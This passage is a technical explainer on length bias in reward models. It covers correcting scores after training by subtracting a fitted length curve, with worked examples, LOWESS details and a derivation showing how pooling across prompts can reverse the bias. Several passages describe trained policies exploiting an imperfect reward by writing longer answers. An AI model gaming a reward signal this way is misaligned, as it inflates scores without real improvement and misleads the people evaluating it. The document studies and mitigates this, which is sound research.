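# Removing length bias from reward model scores by regression after training

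## Why reward models favour long answers, and the idea of subtracting the effect

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Companies that build chatbots rely on these scores because nobody can grade the millions of answers used to train and test a language model. The scores tend to rise with the length of an answer, whether or not the extra text improves it. Researchers call this well-documented flaw length bias.

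Most fixes for length bias change how developers build the reward model or how they train with it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that takes much less work and leaves the reward model unchanged. It estimates how the score rises with length across a batch of answers that have already been scored, then subtracts that trend. They call the result a calibrated reward and use it in place of the original score. In machine learning, "calibrated" more often means that predicted probabilities match how often things happen, but that is not the meaning here.

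### From comparisons to scores

Developers train a reward model on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI model, has chosen the better of two responses to the same prompt. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model to give the chosen response a higher number than the other.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r1 and r2 are the scores of responses y1 and y2, then

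p(y1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes none of the predicted probabilities, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger point that comparisons determine scores only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 4.2 cannot be interpreted by itself, and an answer that scores 4.2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than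 one that scores 3.9 on another.

### What people do with the scores

One use of a reward model is to rank language models. The reward model scores each language model's answer to a prompt and a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the language model's answer wins, and the average of these probabilities over many prompts is its win rate.

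Another is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model.

Reward model scores have the largest consequences when they are used in training. The language model being trained is called the policy, and several methods use the scores to update it. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of answers. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores became the "chosen" and "rejected" members of a pair. DPO then raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities for both.

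Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) train on fresh samples instead. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the answers that scored better than expected more likely. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates answer i relative to the group as (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

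Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. Without it, a policy trained to raise an imperfect score may produce outputs very different from those the reward model was trained on. Lambert notes that many developers now drop the KL penalty when they train models to reason, where the reward often comes from checking an answer and is harder to exploit.

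A bonus that grows with length can change which answer wins, which pairs DPO trains on, and which policy is best under the KL-penalised reward, because answers to the same prompt differ in length. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these.

### Where the bias comes from

Reward models' bias towards long answers starts in the preference data. The developers of the ChatGLM chat models noted in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses. This preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often covers more of the question. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues suggest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) that reward models pick up this correlation between length and comprehensiveness. Replacing the human judges with AI does not help. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling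 by Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did.

Preference data can favour longer answers only somewhat more often than chance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT (questions answered with web sources, judged by people), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, judged by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences).

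Yet the scores from reward models trained on these data correlated strongly with length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. To find out why a slight preference for length in the data became a strong one in the models, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin between the two answers' scores on every training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. On the pairs with large margins, the model usually favoured the longer answer, especially when its choice was wrong. Length is easier to learn than most of what makes an answer good, so a small set of easy pairs has a disproportionate influence on the model.

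Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar amplification in a more controlled test. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep the rest fixed. The models they tested favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The average correlation between the five features and a strong reward model's choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices on the same pairs.

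### What it does to a trained model

A policy trained on a score that rises with length writes longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

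Their best-known experiment replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to a target, 1 − |length / target − 1|. They ran PPO with this reward and had a panel of AI judges compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before PPO.

| Training data | Win rate, PPO with the reward model | Win rate, PPO with length only |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
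| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

Any preference the AI judges had for long answers cannot fully explain the length-only results. Sampling eight answers from the untrained model and keeping the longest won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for length-only training. The researchers suspect that the KL term helped by ruling out padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length through more descriptive writing. Without the KL term, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Whatever the explanation, the learned reward models of 2023 added very little beyond a word count in these tests.

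Those reward models are now old, but training with newer ones can still make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Its average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The benchmark score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, but this gain did not require longer answers. When they scaled each reward down according to the answer's length, the model scored 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

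*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the opposite bias in some state-of-the-art reward models, which overcorrect and penalise verbose answers.

### The subtraction

Huang and colleagues begin by assuming that a score is the sum of two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(L)

Here x is a prompt together with its response, L is the length of the response, r* is the score free of any influence of length, and b(L) is the bonus that goes with length L. The function b is the length curve. For two responses the margin becomes

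r1 − r2 = (r1* − r2*) + (b(L1) − b(L2)).

The first bracket is what users of the reward model want to know. The second is the part of the margin that comes from length, so subtracting it from the margin leaves the first. Because only margins matter, b can be off by a constant as long as the differences it gives between lengths are correct.

Nobody can observe r* or b directly, so the method estimates b by regression. It fits a function that predicts an answer's score from its length alone, using answers the reward model has already scored. This function can be as simple as the average score of answers of similar length. The calibrated score is the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted score. It measures how far an answer scored above or below what is typical for its length.

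Suppose a 400-character answer scores 1.1 and a 1,600-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.5. The longer answer leads by 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 60% chance of being preferred. If the length curve is 0.2 at 400 characters and 1.0 at 1,600, subtracting these values gives calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The shorter answer now leads by 0.4 because its original score was further above the curve.

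The subtraction assumes that the long answers in the batch are, on average, no better than the short ones. If they are better, the fitted curve includes some real quality along with the bias, and subtracting it removes both. Lamparth and colleagues treat the subtraction as one case of a general operation, in which one measures a feature of the responses, estimates how much the score depends on it in a given set of data, and removes that contribution. Statisticians call the straight-line version partialling out. The operation removes an association found in those data, which may or may not match the feature's causal effect, and a different set of answers would give a different estimate.

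### Why not retrain, or just penalise length?

Retraining is meant to keep the reward model from learning the bias. The ChatGLM team grouped its preference pairs by difference in length and balanced each group so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims for a reward model that is about equally accurate whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. The results are uneven. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved (0.67 to 0.62). Retraining also requires the preference data, the model's weights and enough computing power.

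A length penalty replaces the reward model's score r with r − α × length, where α is a chosen constant. Choosing α is hard because reward models score on very different scales. With the value that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work, 0.001 per character, an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by one point, which is a large change if a model's scores span two points and a small one if they span forty. In their tests of ranking language models, this penalty did not help one reward model and made another worse. Li and colleagues found that adding a length term to the reward during training degraded task performance at every weight they tried, because the policy could gain reward simply by being brief.

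Subtracting a fitted curve is also an additive correction, but it should work better because the reward model's own scores determine its size. On answers like those in the batch, a policy that shortens its output loses about as much raw score as the subtraction gives back, so it generally gains little from brevity alone. If a reward model has no length trend, the curve is flat and the scores stay almost the same. If it gives long answers lower scores, the curve slopes downward and the subtraction restores the lost points.

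The method is practical because it needs no new human judgments and no retraining. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on a single processor. The method also works on models the user cannot alter. They applied it to GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, when it was used as a judge. They converted its stated preference probabilities back into margins with the inverse of σ, then fitted those margins against the difference in length.

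## Fitting the length curve: averages, straight lines and local regression

The length curve b(L) gives the typical score at each response length in a scored batch. Researchers have estimated it with methods ranging from a single straight line to a small neural network. A stiff curve can miss the real shape of the trend, while a very flexible one can fit chance differences between a few responses, and subtracting it then adds that noise to the calibrated scores.

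### A straight line

The simplest estimate is b(L) = a + kL. Least squares picks the a and k that make the squared gaps between the line and the scores as small as possible, which gives

k = cov(L, r) / var(L),

the covariance of length and score divided by the variance of length. The constant a cancels out of every margin. What remains is a penalty of k points per character, like the hand-set length penalty except that the scores themselves determine the rate. After the subtraction, the Pearson correlation between score and length (the usual measure of straight-line association, from −1 to +1) is exactly zero on the batch that supplied the line.

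Lamparth and colleagues write the same operation for any number of measured features. If Φ is the list of features φ1, φ2 and so on, their coefficients are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr],

where E is an average over the batch, and the corrected score is r − g_i φ_i for the unwanted feature i. Each coefficient measures how the score changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Subtracting one feature's contribution sets its coefficient to zero and leaves the other coefficients as they were. If the only features are length and a constant, the coefficient on length is the slope k.

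Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a correction of this kind into a reward model called ArmoRM. It rates each response on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a gating network then decides from the prompt how much each rating counts towards the final score. The gate's weights cannot be negative. Since most of the ratings rose with verbosity, any weighted average of them would have risen too. The researchers therefore corrected each rating before it reached the gate:

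r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbose

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating had zero correlation with the verbosity rating on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the least-squares slope. They used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, so λ_i has no simple formula and has to be found by numerical search.

ArmoRM subtracts a predicted verbosity rating instead of a character count. In principle, this rating can distinguish an answer that is long because the question requires it from one that is padded, which a character count cannot do, but it also introduces the verbosity predictor's errors. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on the corrected ratings, so the correction is part of training rather than an adjustment to a finished model.

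A straight line fits badly when the trend bends. Suppose a reward model's bonus climbs steadily by one point over the first 500 characters and then stays flat up to 2,000, with responses spread evenly over that range. The least-squares line has a slope of about 0.31 points per 1,000 characters. Subtracting it removes only 0.125 of the 0.8-point bonus that a 500-character response has over a 100-character one. Responses of 1,000 and 2,000 characters have the same bonus, but the longer one loses 0.31 points relative to the shorter. Huang and colleagues plotted score against length for ten real reward models and found that the relationship was not linear.

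### Averages over a window

Averaging the scores of responses with similar lengths lets the curve take any shape. One way to do this is to group responses into length bins. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* plots average scores in bins of 25 tokens because averages at each length were too noisy. Bins work well for a plot, but when they are used to correct scores, one extra token can push a response into the next bin and change its correction abruptly.

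A moving window avoids fixed edges by centring a fresh bin on each response. Huang and colleagues call their version RC-Mean. It estimates the curve as

b(L) = the average score of all responses whose length is within d of L.

This relies on two assumptions about the batch, besides the assumption that quality does not vary with length. The first is density, meaning that the batch has enough responses near every length of interest. The second is smoothness, meaning that two responses of nearly equal length have nearly equal bonuses. Formally, there is a constant K such that |b(L) − b(L′)| ≤ K × |L − L′| for all lengths L and L′.

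The two assumptions lead to opposite choices of the window width d. Under the smoothness assumption, the true curve changes by at most K × d between the centre of the window and its edge, so a narrow window limits the error from averaging over different lengths. But a narrow window holds few responses, and the random error of an average of m scores is roughly their standard deviation divided by √m. If scores at a given length have a standard deviation of 2, an average of 100 scores has a typical error of 0.2, and an average of 10 has an error of about 0.6.

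Huang and colleagues set d "by intuition" to a quarter of the average length difference between the two responses in a pair. An earlier version of their paper used the full average difference. If a neighbourhood has fewer than 10 responses, RC-Mean does not correct the pair. That threshold is low, because an average over 10 responses has an error of 0.6. The uncorrected pairs, which tend to involve unusually long or short responses, keep their whole length bias while the rest lose it.

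Window averages are also inaccurate at the ends of the length range. If the longest response in a batch has 2,000 characters and d is 200, all its neighbours are shorter and average about 1,900 characters. If the curve rises by one point per 1,000 characters, the estimate is about 0.1 too low, so the longest responses keep part of their length bonus.

### LOWESS, step by step

The other estimator from Huang and colleagues, RC-LWR, replaces the plain average with LOWESS, a method that Cleveland (1979) introduced in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*. At every length it fits a short straight line to the nearby points and keeps only the line's height at that length. Joined together, these heights form a smooth curve. For a batch of n responses with lengths L_j and scores r_j, the procedure is:

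1. **Find the neighbours.** For response i, take the q = ⌈f × n⌉ responses closest to it in length, where f is the bandwidth. Let h_i be the distance to the farthest of them.
2. **Weight them by closeness.** Give neighbour j the "tricube" weight w_ij = (1 − (|L_i − L_j| / h_i)³)³.
3. **Fit a local line.** Find the β0 and β1 that minimise Σ_j w_ij (r_j − β0 − β1 L_j)².
4. **Read off the curve.** Set b(L_i) = β0 + β1 L_i.
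5. **Find the outliers.** Compute each residual e_j = r_j − b(L_j), let s be the median of |e_j|, and give each response a robustness weight δ_j = (1 − (e_j / 6s)²)², or zero if |e_j| is 6s or more.
6. **Refit.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 with weights δ_j × w_ij, then recompute the residuals. Do this a set number of times.
7. **Subtract.** The calibrated score is r_i − b(L_i).

The tricube weight is 1 at the centre, 0.67 halfway to the edge, 0.02 at nine tenths of the way and zero at the edge, so each response's influence on the fit changes gradually as the centre moves. The neighbourhood contains a fixed share of the batch, so it covers a wider range of lengths where responses are sparse. The local line removes most of the error at the ends of the range, because it can slope upwards where an average has to be flat.

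Steps 5 and 6 stop a few extreme scores from bending the curve. A response whose residual is the median size keeps about 95% of its weight, and one whose residual is three times that size keeps 56%. As a side effect, the curve is no longer exactly the average score at each length. If a reward model gives a small group of long responses extremely low scores, LOWESS gives them little weight and fits the curve mostly to the rest.

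According to the documentation of statsmodels, the Python library that Huang and colleagues used, the robustness rounds help most when the noise has extremely heavy tails. Each round takes about as long as the original fit. The rounds may add little for a reward model without extreme scores, but some models do produce them. Huang and colleagues also calibrated 46 models trained with DPO. Such a model can act as a reward model if a response's score is based on how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under its starting model. On one of the 46, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, RC-Mean lowered the score on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.5 to 49.9, whereas RC-LWR never lowered a model's score by as much as 4 points. A plausible explanation is that extreme scores distorted the plain averages.

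Because LOWESS fits local straight lines, it returns a straight line exactly when all the scores lie on one. Subtracting α × L from every score before the fit therefore lowers the curve by α × L as well, and the calibrated scores don't change. Yet Huang and colleagues report an average gain on RewardBench of 2.93 points for RC-LWR alone and 3.11 points for a length penalty followed by RC-LWR. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure. The difference must come from some detail of how they combined the two steps, since applying the penalty first, as described, should make no difference.

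### Bandwidth, data and cost

Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of 1/3 on their two large batches. The first was the roughly 300,000 responses for their training experiment, and the second was about 151,000 responses from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which 184 language models had answered the same 805 prompts. Each local line draws on about 100,000 responses in the first batch and 50,000 in the second. They raised the bandwidth to 0.9 for RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better response, because they worried that it had too few responses at some lengths. Each line there uses nearly 5,400 of the 5,970 responses. They ran three robustness rounds on all three datasets and did not tune the settings to individual reward models.

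The paper describes 1/3 as the default bandwidth in statsmodels, but the library's default is 2/3. The statsmodels documentation from October 2024, around the time the paper appeared, already gave 2/3 as the default and used 1/3 only in code examples. Anyone reproducing the results with the bandwidth unset will fit each line to twice as many responses as the paper states. If Huang and colleagues also left it unset, their published results for the large batches used a bandwidth of 2/3.

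The mistake probably matters little, because the average gain over 33 reward models on RewardBench stayed between 2.68 and 2.97 points for all ten bandwidths tested, from 0.1 to 1.0. Widening the bandwidth from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the largest loss for any model from 2.45 points to 1.01, and the largest gain from 10.09 to 8.79. The paper does not report the same test on the larger batches, where narrow bandwidths should be less noisy because even a tenth of the data is many thousands of responses.

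To find out how much data the method needs, they calibrated random subsets of RewardBench and measured the change in accuracy, averaging over ten draws of each size.

| Share of pairs used | Approximate number of responses | Gain with RC-Mean | Gain with RC-LWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | −0.10 | +1.31 |
| 5% | 300 | +0.34 | +2.42 |
| 10% | 600 | +0.76 | +2.28 |
| 20% | 1,200 | +1.52 | +2.40 |
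| 50% | 3,000 | +1.71 | +2.35 |

RC-LWR reaches its full benefit with about 300 responses. RC-Mean is still improving at 3,000, partly because its 10-neighbour rule exempts many pairs when the batch is small. A few hundred responses are enough for RC-LWR here because the trend is simple and the bandwidth is wide. A curve with a sharp bend would need a narrower bandwidth and therefore more data.

Computing time is a concern only for large batches. According to documentation from the software company TIBCO for a similar function, running time grows with the bandwidth, the number of rounds and the square of the number of points. With 300,000 responses and a bandwidth of 1/3, one full round would require computing 30 billion weights. The usual shortcut is to fit lines only at spaced-out lengths and join the results with straight segments. In statsmodels, the delta setting controls this spacing,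 and the recommended value is 1% of the range. If lengths run from 0 to 5,000 characters, that means about a hundred local fits instead of 300,000. With this shortcut, the 30 seconds that Huang and colleagues needed is quite feasible.

### Responses outside the fitted batch

In all of these experiments, the responses to be corrected were also the ones that supplied the curve. A system that scores new answers as they arrive has to read the correction from a curve it fitted earlier. The easy way is to interpolate. If L lies between two fitted lengths La and Lb, then

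b(L) = b(La) + (L − La) / (Lb − La) × (b(Lb) − b(La)).

With a curve at 2.90 for 600 characters and 3.00 for 700, a new response of 640 characters gets a correction of 2.94.

The library can also run a fresh local fit at any requested length. The source code by Jordan-Squire, Vogel and Perktold first runs LOWESS on the batch to compute the robustness weights, then holds those weights fixed and fits one more line at each new length. This option cannot be combined with the delta shortcut. With either approach, the new response's own score does not affect its correction, so the order in which responses arrive does not matter.

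Neither interpolation nor a local line is reliable beyond the lengths in the batch. Interpolation needs a point on each side, and a local line continues at its last slope. If the longest fitted response has 3,000 characters and the curve is still rising there by 0.5 points per 1,000, extending the line would subtract a further 1.5 points from a 6,000-character response with no data to support it. Holding the curve at its last value is more cautious. Scoring some longer responses and refitting is better still, and takes little work.

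### A learned curve

FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learns the curve with a small neural network. The network encodes a response's length as 32 numbers, the way some language models encode a word's position, and predicts a score r̂ from them. Training maximizes |ρ(r, r̂)|, the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the reward model's scores r and the predictions r̂.

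Doubling or shifting all the predictions does not change their correlation with the scores, and flipping their signs does not change its absolute value. The network therefore learns the shape of the curve but not its height or units. The target shape is still the average score at each length, since that is the function of length that correlates best with the scores. One would have to convert r̂ into score units with a straight-line fit before subtracting it.

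FiMi-RM retrains the reward model instead of subtracting the fitted curve from its scores. It adds |ρ(r, r̂)| to the standard Bradley–Terry loss, this time minimizing it, so that the reward model learns to predict preferences while its scores become less correlated with the curve's predictions. Training alternates between the curve network and the reward model every eight steps, because the bias changes as the reward model does.

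The learned curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A single straight line fits this kind of trend badly. The data came from Anthropic's collection of chatbot dialogues, and the curve may bend at a different length for reward models trained on longer answers.

The paper counts the method of Huang and colleagues among those that assume a linear relationship, which is not quite right. Each local fit is a line, but the fitted values from many such lines can trace a curve. The criticism is partly fair when the bandwidth is wide. At 0.9, each line uses most of the batch, so LOWESS will smooth out a sharp corner at 100 tokens. FiMi-RM's experiments compare it with a fixed length penalty and with ODIN, a reward model that has separate outputs for length and quality. They do not include RC-LWR, so they do not show whether a neural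 network finds a better curve than LOWESS does.

The retraining reduced length bias, as intended. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the better response was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where it was shorter. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. A policy trained with DPO on the retrained model's choices averaged 174 tokens per answer, compared with 254 for a policy trained on the uncorrected model's choices. Its length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often it would beat a baseline if their answers were equally long, was 62.2%, compared with 58.6%.

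### A worked example, and why a fixed penalty depends on the scale

Removing the whole fitted trend is not always wise, and Huang and colleagues add a multiplier, the calibration constant γ, to control how much of it goes:

calibrated margin = (r1 − r2) − γ × (b(L1) − b(L2))

γ controls how much of the fitted length trend is subtracted from the reward scores, from none at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1. The right value depends on whether longer answers really are better in the data.

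Suppose two responses answer the same prompt. Response A has 1,800 characters and scores 4.2, while B has 600 characters and scores 3.5. The length curve gives 3.9 at A's length and 2.9 at B's, so a response of A's length typically leads one of B's length by 1.0. A's raw lead is only 0.7, and subtracting 1.0 leaves a margin of −0.3, so B now wins. With γ = 0.5, the correction subtracts only 0.5, and A keeps a lead of 0.2. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, which doesn't use the curve, subtracts 1.2 points for A's 1,200 extra characters and leaves a margin of −0.5.

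Now multiply all the scores by 10. The reward model's preferences are the same as before, since every response keeps its rank.

| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw margin, A minus B | +0.7 | +7 |
| Difference on the length curve | 1.0 | 10 |
| Calibrated margin, γ = 1 | −0.3 | −3 |
| Calibrated margin, γ = 0.5 | +0.2 | +2 |
| Margin after a penalty of 0.001 per character | −0.5 | +5.8 |

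The fitted curve scales with the scores, so every calibrated margin keeps its sign. This holds exactly for all the subtraction methods above because averages and least-squares lines scale with the data, the tricube weights depend only on length, and the robustness weights depend on each residual relative to the median residual. The penalty, however, stays at 1.2 points at any scale. It was large enough to reverse the original margin but is small compared with the new one, so A wins again.

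Real reward models differ in score scale by far more than a factor of 10. Huang and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between score and length on RewardBench before and after each correction. The score ranges below are approximate.

| Reward model | Score range | Original | After RC-LWR | After penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | −4 to 4 | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
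| GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg | −15 to 15 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −12 to 2 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The first three models have nearly the same length bias. The penalty overcorrects InternLM2, removes about a third of the correlation for GRM, and does nothing for Eurus, because a point or two is negligible when scores are in the hundreds. OffsetBias had almost no bias to begin with, and after the penalty its scores clearly favor short answers. The near-zero correlations after RC-LWR are expected, because the method fits its curve to the same responses and removes their trend. They do confirm that one bandwidth works across very different score scales.

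The effect of a length penalty also depends on how much the lengths vary. About 60% of the pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same penalty per character has a larger effect on AlpacaEval. Researchers accordingly use very different rates. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At roughly four characters to a token, the rate of 0.001 per character subtracts only 0.4 points per 100 tokens.

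Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the penalty's weakness comes from scale alone. They tried ten rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 on RewardBench. A rate of 0.001 worked best, with an average gain of 2.18 points, while some of the others made accuracy collapse. Standardising each reward model's scores to the same mean and spread before applying the penalty raised the gain to 2.75, slightly below RC-LWR's 2.93. On this benchmark, most of the curve's advantage over a penalty therefore comes from matching each model's scale rather than from following the bends.

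## Prompts and reference responses as the basis for comparison

A length curve can change a lot depending on the batch of responses it is fitted to. Huang and colleagues fit one curve to all the responses in a batch, whatever their prompts. But a question about a capital city gets a one-line answer, a request for a business plan gets several pages, and a reward model may score every business plan above any answer about capitals. The curve then rises partly because of differences between prompts.

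Those differences don't matter in use, because best-of-n selection, training and win rates all compare answers to the same prompt. The relevant quantity is how much the score changes when an answer to a given prompt gets longer, and a curve fitted across prompts can give a very inaccurate estimate of it.

### What a pooled slope measures

For a straight line, the two influences separate exactly. Write each length as the average length for its prompt plus a deviation, L = L̄ + l, and each score in the same way, r = r̄ + e. The deviations average zero within every prompt, so the cross terms vanish:

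cov(L, r) = cov(L̄, r̄) + cov(l, e)

var(L) = var(L̄) + var(l)

The least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Define the between-prompt slope as k_between = cov(L̄, r̄) / var(L̄), the within-prompt slope as k_within = cov(l, e) / var(l), and w = var(L̄) / var(L), the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts. Then

k_pooled = w × k_between + (1 − w) × k_within.

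Lamparth and colleagues give the same decomposition for any number of features, with matrices as the weights.

Subtracting k_pooled × L from every score leaves a within-prompt slope of

k_within − k_pooled = w × (k_within − k_between).

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or every prompt has the same average length. If the between-prompt slope is steeper, the correction is too large and gives short answers an advantage. With w close to 1, this new bias is larger than the old one when the between-prompt slope is more than about twice a positive within-prompt slope. If instead prompts that call for long answers tend to get low scores, perhaps because they are hard, the pooled slope is too small or even negative, and the bias towards long answers remains or grows.

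Take two prompts with three answers each. The answers to prompt A have 100, 200 and 300 tokens and score 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The answers to prompt B have 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens and score 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2. On both prompts an extra token is worth 0.001 points. The prompt averages are 200 tokens and 3.1 points for A, and 1,000 tokens and 7.1 points for B, which makes the between-prompt slope 4 / 800 = 0.005. The variance of length is 160,000 between prompts and about 6,667 within them, so w = 0.96 and

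k_pooled = 0.96 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00484.

| Prompt | Tokens | Raw score | After subtracting 0.00484 per token | After subtracting 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.0 | 2.52 | 2.9 |
| A | 200 | 3.1 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| A | 300 | 3.2 | 1.75 | 2.9 |
| B | 900 | 7.0 | 2.64 | 6.1 |
| B | 1,000 | 7.1 | 2.26 | 6.1 |
| B | 1,100 | 7.2 | 1.88 | 6.1 |

After the pooled correction, the within-prompt slope is −0.00384. The bias is nearly four times as strong as before and reversed, so the shortest answer to each prompt scores highest. The within-prompt correlation between score and length has moved from +1 to −1, but the pooled correlation is exactly zero. Anyone who checked only the pooled correlation would conclude that the bias was gone. The example is extreme, but Lamparth and colleagues measured such sign flips in real reward models after a LOWESS correction.

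The example also exposes a gap in the reasoning behind the pooled fit. Huang and colleagues formally assume that the true margin between two answers to the same prompt averages zero, whatever their lengths. Suppose every answer to A has a true score of 2.9, every answer to B has a true score of 6.1, and the length bonus is 0.001 per token. These values reproduce all six raw scores, and every true margin is zero, as the assumption requires. The pooled fit still estimates the bonus at 0.00484 per token. It therefore also requires that a prompt's general level of scores be unrelated to the typical length of its answers.

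Preference training gives no reason to expect this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which response the reward model prefers. But the shift can change the correction. If we subtract 4 from all the scores for prompt B, the between-prompt slope is zero, the pooled slope is 0.00004, and the correction removes almost nothing. If we subtract 8 instead, the pooled slope is −0.00476, and the "correction" makes the bonus for length almost six times as large.

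How much this matters depends on w, and therefore on the makeup of the batch. Five samples from one language model often have similar lengths, so most of the variation in length is between prompts. A batch that mixes many language models has more variation within prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average answer on the March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard had 478 characters for one model and 2,616 for another. The pooled curve for the same reward model could therefore need little correction on AlpacaEval but a great deal on samples from a single language model.

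### When a local fit avoids the problem

LOWESS handles the two-prompt example well if each prompt has enough answers. Suppose each had 100, over the same length ranges as before, and the bandwidth were 1/3. Each local line would then be fitted to the 67 nearest answers. These would all be answers to A around 200 tokens and answers to B around 1,000 tokens, so the slope in both places would be the within-prompt slope of 0.001. The curve would still be much higher for B than for A, but that difference doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

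This works because the prompts occupy separate ranges of length. In a real batch the ranges overlap, and a narrow bandwidth no longer helps.

Suppose thousands of prompts have typical answer lengths spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 tokens, the answers to each prompt are scattered evenly on both sides of its typical length, and the two slopes are still 0.005 and 0.001. A 1,000-token answer may be a long answer to a prompt that usually gets 900 tokens or a short answer to one that usually gets 1,100, but on average it belongs to a prompt that usually gets 1,000. Likewise, an 1,100-token answer belongs on average to a prompt that usually gets 1,100. Moving along the curve from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens therefore means moving to different prompts, and the average score rises by 0.5 points instead of 0.1.

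Away from the ends of the range, the curve of average score against length rises by 0.005 per token. More data and a narrower bandwidth only make the estimate of this curve more accurate. Subtracting the curve leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.004, slightly worse than the slope left by the straight line in the two-prompt example. Huang and colleagues had so many prompts in their batches that a local window could not have isolated the answers to one prompt.

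### Centring within each prompt

The direct remedy is to remove the prompt averages before fitting. For each answer, subtract the average score and average length of all the answers to its prompt, then fit a line through the deviations:

k_within = Σ (L − L̄)(r − r̄) / Σ (L − L̄)²

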